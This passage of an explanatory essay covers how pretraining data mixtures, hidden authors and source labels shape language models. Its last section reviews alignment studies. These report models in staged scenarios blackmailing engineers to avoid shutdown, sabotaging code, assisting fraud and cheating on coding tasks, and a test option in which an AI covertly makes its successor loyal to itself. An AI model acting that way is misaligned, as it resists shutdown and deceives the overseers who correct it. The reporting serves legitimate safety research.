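Belenki and colleagues also compared mixtures using models with 510 million parameters. Lower average loss on the training domains only weakly predicted higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.84 for average loss on end-task text. Among their eight 1-billion-parameter models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training domains had the lowest test accuracy, 35.2%, though by only a tenth of a percentage point.

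These results do not make cross-entropy a poor measure of ability, since loss on suitable text predicted test scores well.

### Do sensible targets lead to similar mixtures?

The choice of target would matter much less if every reasonable target led to similar weights. Several groups have optimised weights for the seven domains of SlimPajama, a public dataset. The table gives each domain's percentage share of training. Belenki and colleagues reported the DoGE weights used here.

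| Domain | Average loss (Shukor) | Average loss (Belenki) | Average loss (DoGE) | OpenHermes loss (Shukor) | End-task loss (Belenki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 12.1 | 13.4 | 19.7 | 36.9 | 45.8 |
| C4 | 25.1 | 22.8 | 27.9 | 27.8 | 29.5 |
| Books | 9.5 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 24.1 |
| arXiv papers | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| GitHub code | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| Stack Exchange | 17.9 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 0.1 |
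| Wikipedia | 17.0 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The three mixtures for average loss are fairly similar, although the groups used different methods and model sizes. Switching from Shukor and colleagues' weights to Belenki and colleagues' would replace about 8% of the training text. Changing the target has a larger effect. Switching from average loss to OpenHermes replaces about 27% of the text in Shukor and colleagues' mixture, and switching from average loss to end tasks replaces 54% in Belenki and colleagues'. The OpenHermes and end-task mixtures differ by about 30%, even though both are meant to produce useful answers.

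Some of this variation comes from the methods rather than the targets. Belenki and colleagues also tried a method that needs less compute, using only seven small models, one for each domain. For the same average-loss target, its weights differed from their main result by about 21%. But when they used this method for both targets, the average-loss and end-task weights still differed by 50%.

A compromise mixture can work well even when the best mixture for each target differs. Belenki and colleagues also used the less compute-intensive method to choose weights for the sum of the two targets. The table shows the change in losses from the mixture chosen only for the training domains.

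| Target | Change in training-domain loss | Change in end-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| End tasks only | +0.258 | −0.129 |
| Both | +0.014 | −0.064 |

The compromise achieved half of the improvement on end tasks with about 6% of the degradation on the training domains. A developer who cares about both kinds of text can therefore avoid most of the conflict, but adding the two averages is a decision about how much to weight each.

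In Xu and Zheng's experiments with five kinds of logic puzzle, a moderate share of the mixture suited every kind, but their fitted curves put the best share at about 10% for ciphers and 35% for constraint puzzles. The five best shares add up to 102%, so a mixture could come close to all of them but not match them exactly. Xu and Zheng then trained models on six new mixtures and compared two ways of scoring mixtures with the fitted curves. Predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the models' final accuracy after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the score used to choose their recommended mixture, which was based on relative gains, had a correlation of only 0.44. Six mixtures are too few to measure either correlation precisely, but the same curves can evidently favour different mixtures under two reasonable scores.

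A weaker form of the reply is that quite different mixtures can produce equally good models. The best evidence for this is the Bayesian reweighting study, which trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from the Pile and gave them 13 tests.

| Mixture | Web pages (Pile-CC) | Wikipedia | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own method | 59% | 31% | 48.5% |
| DoReMi | 61% | 7% | 47.9% |
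| RegMix | 87% | 2% | 48.2% |
| Web pages only | 100% | 0% | 47.8% |

The averages lie within 0.7 percentage points of each other, but scores on individual tests differ more. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the model trained only on web pages scored 36.0% and the one trained with the study's own method scored 31.5%. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the web-only model scored lower, at 67.2% compared with 70.2%.

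Models with similar average test scores can also differ greatly in what they predict well. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the CHAMELEON and RegMix models scored within half a point of each other on average, but RegMix's loss on Wikipedia was 0.80 nats per token higher. The tests in these studies are mainly in English and focus on common sense, reading and general knowledge, so similar scores are weak evidence that models are equally good at programming or other languages.

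More specialised targets lead to more extreme weights. When the developer cares about only one domain, Shukor and colleagues' laws usually give it almost all the weight. The end-task weights in the SlimPajama table give GitHub code 0.1% of the training text, which would be a poor choice for a programming assistant.

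## Does web text come from one process or many?

Developers set weights for domains such as books, code and forum posts, but each domain includes many kinds of writer. Suppose someone asks on a forum whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. A biologist answers carefully, a beginner guesses, someone makes a joke, and an automated account posts an advertisement. All four replies belong to the same domain and have the same weight in training, although their sources differ in knowledge, aims and honesty. A generating process is whatever produced a piece of text in a given situation, whether a person, an institution, a program or another model, so this forum page has at least five, counting the person who asked.

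Text under a narrower label can still come from many processes. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) points out that web pages about Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, range from biographies to jokes about his surname, and that ordinary pretraining treats them as equivalent. Even a single Wikipedia article may have hundreds of editors.

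The loss averages over tokens regardless of who wrote them. But the next token often depends on the writer, so a model can lower its loss by using clues about the source. A biologist and a beginner would probably continue "This mushroom is" differently, and the earlier sentences help the model tell which of them is writing.

### Predicting the author as well as the text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model that predicts the next word at least sometimes forms a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that this representation affects its predictions. Andreas describes the production of text in three steps. A population supplies a writer with certain beliefs and desires, the writer forms an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to the words, which are the only part of this process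 that reaches the training data.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict. Each article has one author, so articles by A-type and B-type authors are consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without indicating who wrote each one.

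Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

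The experiment shows that a network can recover hidden authors from text alone. But Andreas had built the three types into the data, and people's beliefs are much less tidy than two lists of statements. He therefore also discusses a study of real text, in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. The value of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were positive or negative, and fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Tone is only one property of a reviewer, however, and the network still made serious grammatical mistakes. Andreas adds that real training data also include text with no particular intention behind it and text produced by automated programs.

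A related account, the simulator view, distinguishes a language model from the characters that appear in its output. It compares the model to a law of physics, which governs the movements of both a stone and a bird but does not share the bird's aims. Likewise, a model can continue a politician's speech and then a rival's reply without having either politician's goals. It can also predict an incompetent speaker as readily as a competent one.

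*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits ideas of this kind to Andreas, the pseudonymous writer janus and several others. It illustrates them with a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. Before any training as an assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. Predicting such a story well requires keeping track of what Linda does not know, what David wants, and what kind of story the author is telling. A text by one person can therefore require a model to represent several people, some of them fictional.

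On either account, it makes little sense to ask what a pretrained model as a whole believes. Andreas notes that if the writers of the training text have incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model to adopt one consistent set. It can represent a writer who thinks a particular mushroom is edible and another who thinks it is poisonous, and predict what each would write next.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

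Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a writer can require more ability than the writer has. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The writer can pick 53 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,233, but a model that has read "3,233" has to find the factors to predict what comes next. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no ordinary computer can factor the product in a reasonable time.

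Much ordinary text has some of this difficulty. A scientific paper reports the results of an experiment that the model cannot run. A writer may spend days on a passage, while the model has to predict each token after a fixed number of internal steps. People can make mistakes without knowing which ones they would make, but predicting those mistakes requires that knowledge.

A better predictor could gain more on some of these examples than on others. The product determines its prime factors, so those tokens have zero entropy and a sufficiently capable model could avoid all the loss on them. If nothing earlier in a paper determines the result of an experiment, some of the loss on that result is entropy, which no model can remove.

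Yudkowsky also imagines someone making up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", with almost no effort. An extremely capable predictor that had read all of the person's earlier posts might give "mongo" a probability of 20%. If "mongo" were one token, the loss would be 1.6 nats, compared with 11.5 nats for a model that gave equal probability to all 100,278 tokens in OLMo 2 1B's vocabulary.

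Commenters on the essay objected that it proves something about the training task, while its title makes a claim about the trained model. Astral Codex Ten gives an example of how far the two can differ. When Anthropic examined how Claude predicts the end of a line of text, it found the model tracking its position along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, which nobody could have inferred from the task. Other commenters questioned Yudkowsky's statement that the prediction task is harder than being a human, since people do not perform human tasks perfectly either. He accepted the more modest claim that the task continues to reward improvement beyond human ability, which the list of primes is enough to establish.

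Yudkowsky also thinks that when a model predicts text by many writers, the hard part is probably identifying the writer. If so, the model would need more than a separate imitation of each writer and a simple mechanism for choosing between them. Much of the work of prediction would be common to all writers, even though their texts come from different processes.

### A mixture of hidden sources

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical model of hidden writers in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Each document begins with a random choice of source, which they call a concept. The source then produces the document as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between states and emits a token from each one. The reader sees the tokens but not the source or the states. The probability of moving to a given state depends only on the current state,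 and each source has its own set of these probabilities.

The ideal prediction is then an average over the possible sources:

P(next token | prefix) = Σ P(next token | source, prefix) × P(source | prefix)

The last factor comes from Bayes' rule, as in Belenki and colleagues' blend of labelled domains. Here the sources have no labels, and their frequencies in the data replace the mixture weights.

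Suppose customers write 20% of the reviews on a website and professional testers write the other 80%, and every sentence either praises or criticises the product. Customers usually love a product or hate it, so each sentence has the same attitude as the one before it 90% of the time. Testers try to be balanced, so they repeat the previous sentence's attitude only 30% of the time. Both groups begin half of their reviews with praise.

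After three sentences of praise, the probability of the text is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 if a customer wrote it and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 if a tester did. Multiplying each by its group's frequency gives 0.081 for customers and 0.036 for testers. The probability that the writer is a customer is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.036), or 69%. The probability that the next sentence is also praise is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.3 = 0.72.

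| Text so far | Probability that the writer is a customer | Probability that the next sentence is praise |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence of praise | 20% | 42% |
| Two | 43% | 56% |
| Three | 69% | 72% |
| Four | 87% | 82% |

The predictor's parameters are the same in every row, and only the text changes. A model doesn't need a label that says "customer" to produce the table, as long as its predictions change with the prefix in the same way.

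In this example each state produces only one kind of sentence, so the state is visible. In general, the predictor also has to average over the states the source might be in. For instance, a happy or an unhappy reviewer could write "It arrived on Tuesday".

Xie and colleagues used the model to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. One of their example prompts states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends partway through a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. If short biographies are one of the hidden sources, the examples make that source more probable, and a nationality often follows a name in a biography.

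A prompt like this is unusual text, because a real biography would not jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. Xie and colleagues prove that enough examples still identify the right source if each one provides more evidence about the source than the unnatural jumps take away. They measure the evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sources' predictions. In the review example, each additional sentence by a customer provides on average 0.79 nats of evidence against the writer being a tester. If testers repeated their attitude 88% of the time instead of 30%, they would be much harder to tell from customers, but confusing the two would also do little harm to the predictions. Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this last point for sources that do not meet the evidence condition.

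### Tests of the mixture account

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from five hidden Markov models. They trained two kinds of network on them. Transformers are the design behind today's large language models, and LSTMs are an older design that reads text one token at a time. Both did better when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, the results were:

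| Model | Loss on held-out text (nats) | Correct answers from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the two larger transformers but used the examples much better, perhaps because its design resembles a hidden Markov model. Average loss alone therefore does not show how well a model can identify a source from a prompt. The gap between the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers is less informative because it is within the margin of error.

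When Xie and colleagues then trained on documents from a single source, additional examples in the prompt no longer helped. Training on random text containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens did not work either, so variety alone was not enough. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five sources that were absent from training. The researchers had built the five-source structure into their training data themselves. Their experiment shows that such a structure can produce in-context learning, but not that web text has it.

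The failure on new sources suggests that a model can only choose among the sources it saw in training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that this depends on the number of training sources. They trained transformers on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each source was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example had eight input numbers and an output, the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The model saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from the examples before it.

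The models were compared with two ideal methods. The Bayesian method for the training sources averages the weight lists used in training, giving more influence to those that fit the examples better, and has the lowest possible training loss. Ridge regression can estimate any list of weights, including ones not used in training, and shrinks its estimates toward zero when the evidence is weak.

With up to about 64 sources, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian method for the training sources and did badly on new ones. With more, it moved towards ridge regression and began to solve problems from sources it had never seen. Training on more sequences from each source brought the model closer to the Bayesian method when there were 16,384 sources or fewer, but closer to ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. The model had plenty of data about each source, since a run of 128 million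 sequences contains about 7,800 for each of 16,384 sources.

With more than about 64 sources, the transformer also had a higher training loss than the Bayesian method. It did well on new sources because it had not fully minimised its training objective. A model that divides its training data perfectly into the original sources would do worse on new ones.

These results limit the Bayesian account without refuting it. Ridge regression is the Bayesian method for a world in which the weights can take any values from a bell curve. The transformer made predictions suited to that world, although the weights behind its training data came from a finite list. The experiment used small models, simple weighted sums and squared error in place of the log score, so the threshold does not carry over to language. In the experiment, larger models had a higher threshold, and a stronger penalty on large parameters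 lowered it. The model and its training therefore affect which sources it separates, as does the text.

### Can text determine the number of processes?

Any collection of text can be divided into sources in many ways. At one extreme, the whole web is a single source that produces every document with the right frequency. At the other, each distinct document has its own source, which produces nothing else. A given document has the same probability under both descriptions, and under a vast number of descriptions in between.

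Xie and colleagues' mathematical model has the same ambiguity. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) points out that the model's separate hidden Markov models can all be combined into one. In the review example, the combined process has four states: customer praise, customer criticism, tester praise and tester criticism. It starts in a customer state 20% of the time and never moves between customer and tester states. This single process gives every possible review the same probability as the two separate processes do together, so no number of reviews could show which description is correct.

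We can rule out a single process only if we limit how complicated a process may be. Suppose we allow one process in which the attitude of each sentence depends only on the attitude of the sentence before it. The version that best fits the reviews repeats the previous attitude 42% of the time and begins 8.8% of its reviews with three sentences of praise. On the website, 11.7% of reviews begin that way, so a process this simple can't account for them, though a more complicated single process still could.

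One reply is that a division can be justified by making prediction simpler. Describing the two groups of reviewers takes only three numbers: the share of customers in one group and the rate at which each group repeats its attitude. A separate source for every possible ten-sentence review would require 1,023 numbers, and estimating them would take far more text. A learner with limited capacity or data therefore has reason to prefer some divisions to others. The size of the gain also matters, because dividing reviewers who write in nearly the same way hardly improves the predictions. But this argument is no help in choosing between two processes and one process with four states, since both require the same three numbers.

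Another reply appeals to causal facts about authorship. Customers write some of the reviews and testers write the others, so if the testers' magazine closed, their reviews would stop and the customers' would continue. Developers cause changes of this kind when they filter or reweight text. If a filter removed every tester's reviews, the probability that praise follows praise would rise from 42% to 90%. This rise could not be predicted from the overall frequencies alone. It could be predicted from the combined process, but only by keeping track of which states belong to the testers, which is the same as the original division.

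Even when we know how a text was produced, we can count the processes behind it in more than one way. If an employee drafts a press release, a lawyer changes it and an executive approves it, we could count three processes, or count the company as one. Andreas treats each text as the product of a person at a particular moment and in a particular state of mind, which would make one person many processes over a lifetime. Many processes produced the web's text, but any exact count depends on the purpose of counting.

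### Training with source labels

If a text's source affects how a model learns from it, labelling the source should change what the model learns, even when the text and its weight in the mixture stay the same. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies. They estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

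Allen-Zhu and Li then added seven tokens of low-quality text for every token of useful text. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. When they put one special token at the start of every useful text, the model stored half as much as it had without the low-quality text. By these figures, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without the low-quality text, 5 million with it, and 50 million with both the low-quality text and the token.

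The special token made the source of the useful text easy to recognise, and training then gave more of the model's capacity to that source. The token did not increase the share of useful text or indicate that the text was useful. Competition for capacity therefore depends on whether a model can tell two kinds of text apart, and not only on their weights. This was an extreme case, though, because the token was always correct, the biographies were artificial, and low-quality text without the token did much less harm when facts were common. With 1,000 appearances of each fact, it reduced storage by a factor of only 1.3, compared with a model that saw each fact 100 times and no low-quality text.

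Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they placed the address of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page. They did not count the model's predictions of the address itself in the loss. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. Their main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters:

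| Training | Tokens (billions) | Perplexity on held-out text | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 | 13.2 | 55.7% |
| With web addresses | 160 | 13.3 | 56.7% |
| Standard, with more text | 240 | 12.9 | 56.7% |

The labelled model matched the average score of a model trained on 50% more text, although its perplexity was no better than the standard model's. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing each address with a code that doesn't describe the site, and from this they conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. They trained only one model for each row, and the labelled model scored lower than the standard one on three of the ten tests. The one-point gain in the average is therefore less convincing on its own than alongside the similar gains they found for other model sizes and collections of web pages.

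The labels also changed how the model responded to a prompt. On a common-sense test without worked examples, the labelled model scored 54.7%. Its score rose to 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website and fell to 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the labelled model produce less toxic text. It had a similar but smaller effect on the standard model, which suggests that ordinary pretraining had already linked the address with a style of writing.

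These are differences between websites, and a website may have millions of authors. The experiment also gave the model the source rather than making it infer the source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) suggests that this has a drawback. The study trained models on artificial text from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that build a sequence by repeatedly replacing symbols. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the text's hidden properties from short prompts, but about equally good with longer ones. Training without labels apparently gives a model more practice at recognising a source from a few words. Artificial grammars make that skill easy to measure, but the results don't show how large the drawback is for ordinary language.

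### Features for characters

Researchers have also looked for traces of different speakers inside models trained without source labels. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic collect this evidence to support their persona selection model. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose replies users see.

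Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found a GPT-4o feature linked to harmful behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it increased harmful behaviour, and weakening it had the opposite effect.

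Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's internal activity for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. They could break the "evil" direction down into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, each active on text that illustrated it. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. The same direction existed in the models before they were trained as assistants. In those earlier models, it seemed to represent similar human characters.

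Researchers could change a model's behaviour by changing these features, so they are more than patterns that an outside classifier can detect. But most of them represent traits, which thousands of writers can share. They also describe the speaker in a text, who may not be its author. A feature that responds to a villain's lines in a novel is tracking the villain, but the process that produced those lines is the novelist. The findings support Andreas's claim that models represent properties of speakers, but they do not show that a model divides its training data by author.

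Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence may be biased. Features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features formed later, so researchers would find too many of the features the account predicts. They also discuss behaviour that seems to fit no character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, then told the user it was wrong, and finally said it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a poor portrayal of the Assistant, as when an actor receives contradictory directions. That may be right, but it makes the account difficult to test, because other strange answers could be explained the same way.

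Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals that belong to none of its personas. It notes that developers greatly increased such training during 2025 and that this may make models less like personas.

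## Do the weights change a model's conduct as well as its skills?

If pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of speaker, the mixture weights should affect how it behaves when a developer asks it to speak as an AI assistant. The most direct test is to train models with the same design and loss, vary only the share of one kind of text, and compare their behavior.

### Text about AI systems

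The web contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people and research on how models might deceive their developers. A model may use this text to predict what an AI assistant would do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens.

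One model trained on the unmodified text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI, which were 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For two more, they kept the original text and added synthetic documents in which AI systems face a serious decision and behave badly in one model's data and well in the other's. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens, or 5.5 billion tokens.

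The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it involved something like deception or the pursuit of power. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents.

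The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after training as an assistant. That training was the same for every model and used 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies.

| Text about AI | Matching questions, before | Other questions, before | Matching questions, after | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
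| Removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Adding examples of good conduct had by far the largest effect. The effect was just as strong on the questions without matching documents, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Most of it remained after assistant training. A domain with a weight of 1% can therefore change a model's choices, at least in a test of this kind.

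The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that answered at random would score 50%, and scores of 45% and 51% are close to that. The model trained on unchanged text was also the most inclined to pick an option because of its position, so part of its score may reflect poor understanding of the questions rather than a tendency to misbehave. A model can also get a low score without the added documents. Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which trained on more than ten times as much text and without these documents, chose the misaligned action 14% of the time with the same prompt.

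Late text had a disproportionate effect, as it did with mathematics in midtraining. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, which used 500 million synthetic tokens instead of 5.5 billion. Before assistant training, models trained on documents about good conduct chose the misaligned action 1% of the time, while those trained on documents about bad conduct chose it 74% of the time, well above chance. After assistant training, the figures were 14% and 48%.

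The effect was also narrow. The models differed little on a standard personality questionnaire. In a separate test, stories about kind and loyal AI companions made up 1% to 2% of midtraining and helped much less than documents that resembled the questions. The documents about good conduct lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Each mixture had only one training run, so some of these smaller differences may be due to chance.

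One surprising result in the table is that the model given text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the model trained on unchanged text, 27% of the time against 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier for later training to target.

### Toxic text that made correction easier

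That suggestion comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4's filtered web pages, plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, up to 25% of the text. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so any change came from the added posts.

They then asked the models to continue 3,000 prompts, many of them hostile to minority groups, and used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The comparison includes several ways of correcting a model, such as steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes.

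| Correction | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Finetuning on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the one trained without them, but it was less toxic with each correction in the table. This advantage was small for ordinary finetuning and large for steering.

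Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the comparison has to include loss as well as toxicity. The model trained only on clean text had a loss of 2.60 nats per token without steering and 2.88 with strong steering. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and its loss was only 2.65. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, a large increase for only a few more points of reduction in toxicity.

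Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has separate internal directions, so some concepts overlap. If a concept is rare in training, its direction overlaps more with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing the rare concept damages the others too. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, the overlap fell sharply as the rare sequences became more common. In the language models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when 4chan posts made up 25% of the training data.

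Steered models were least toxic when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data. Toxicity rose again with larger shares, though the best share may differ for larger models. Strong steering also reduced the success rate of attacks designed to elicit harmful replies, to 38.5% for the model trained on 4chan posts and 46% for the other. That difference, 15 prompts out of 200, could be due to chance.

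Even so, the study is good evidence against the simple rule that a model's conduct matches its pretraining data. The rule held for the models straight after pretraining but failed once the researchers corrected them. We therefore can't predict a finished model's conduct from its mixture weights without knowing what training follows.

### Labelling or removing text

If a model benefits from learning what bad text looks like, developers might keep such text and label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had already tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Their method, conditional training, uses a separate model to score the training text by how well it fits human preferences. The language model learns to predict text given its score, and developers can later ask it for the kind of text that scores well. The method still trains the model with the log score and removes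 nothing from the mixture. Like the web addresses in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels only identify the kind of text the model is reading.

Conditional training reduced undesirable output, such as offensive comments and personal information, by up to tenfold. It did not reduce performance on other tasks, and it worked much better than standard pretraining followed by finetuning with feedback. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), notes that conditional training outperformed four other methods with two exceptions. Penalising the model for predicting undesirable text made it better at resisting attempts to provoke toxic replies, and filtering gave better results on a programming test.

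Later projects have rewritten harmful text into safe versions or added text about how an assistant should behave. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that received such additions from the first token of pretraining. The researchers trained the finished models further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material to see whether the effect would last. All the models then did worse on tests of values, but those with the early additions stayed ahead. Their resistance to attack weakened, however, with the share of harmful requests that succeeded rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%. A mixture can therefore preserve good answers about values without preserving resistance to manipulation.

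Removing a whole subject gives clearer results, because it changes what the model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text on areas of biology that could help someone cause harm. The resulting models did as well as unfiltered models on general tests but poorly on questions about the missing subject. Finetuning for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens did not restore the knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two recent studies in which undoing this kind of filtering took orders of magnitude more compute than undoing other safeguards. It adds that researchers had not yet tested this in models trained on biological sequences.

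Giving a topic zero weight works well for keeping out knowledge that a model cannot infer from the rest of its text. It works less well for preventing a kind of conduct, because a model can learn a new way of behaving from a few examples that use knowledge it already has. Removing text about AI also left Tice and colleagues' model with little information about how an AI should act. Before assistant training, its answers on the personality tests were closer to random than the other models' answers.

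### Tests on larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training in mathematics, coding and related questions, with no safety training.

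The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. In seven tests of conversational replies, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. The copy trained on good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, while the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, in tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

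OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making AI safety more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaves. That would fit Li and colleagues' findings. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and notes that different documents, more text or earlier insertion might work better.

Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion two months later. In staged scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which covered conversations but not work with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned in pretraining, many of them from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI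 in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But they did not train a model without the science fiction, so the source of the expectations remains a hypothesis.

To change the expectation, Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that act on them. A large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic also finetuned models on conversations. Examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave lowered the rate in a group of similar scenarios only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. Anthropic says it has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

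The two companies tested different things, so their results are compatible. Anthropic's documents explain why an AI should act in a certain way, while OpenAI's present fictional cases of good or bad choices. Anthropic found that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but its training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Documents may therefore have a lasting effect mainly when later training rewards the same behaviour.

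Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports improvement on most alignment tests but not all. *Constitutional midtraining* (2026) reports that training on documents about an AI's principles weakened a tendency to blackmail that later finetuning introduced, but several other benefits disappeared after that finetuning. Later training can also change conduct broadly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on dozens of tests from rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that still sabotaged code and assisted fraud in staged tasks.

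### What would show a lasting goal

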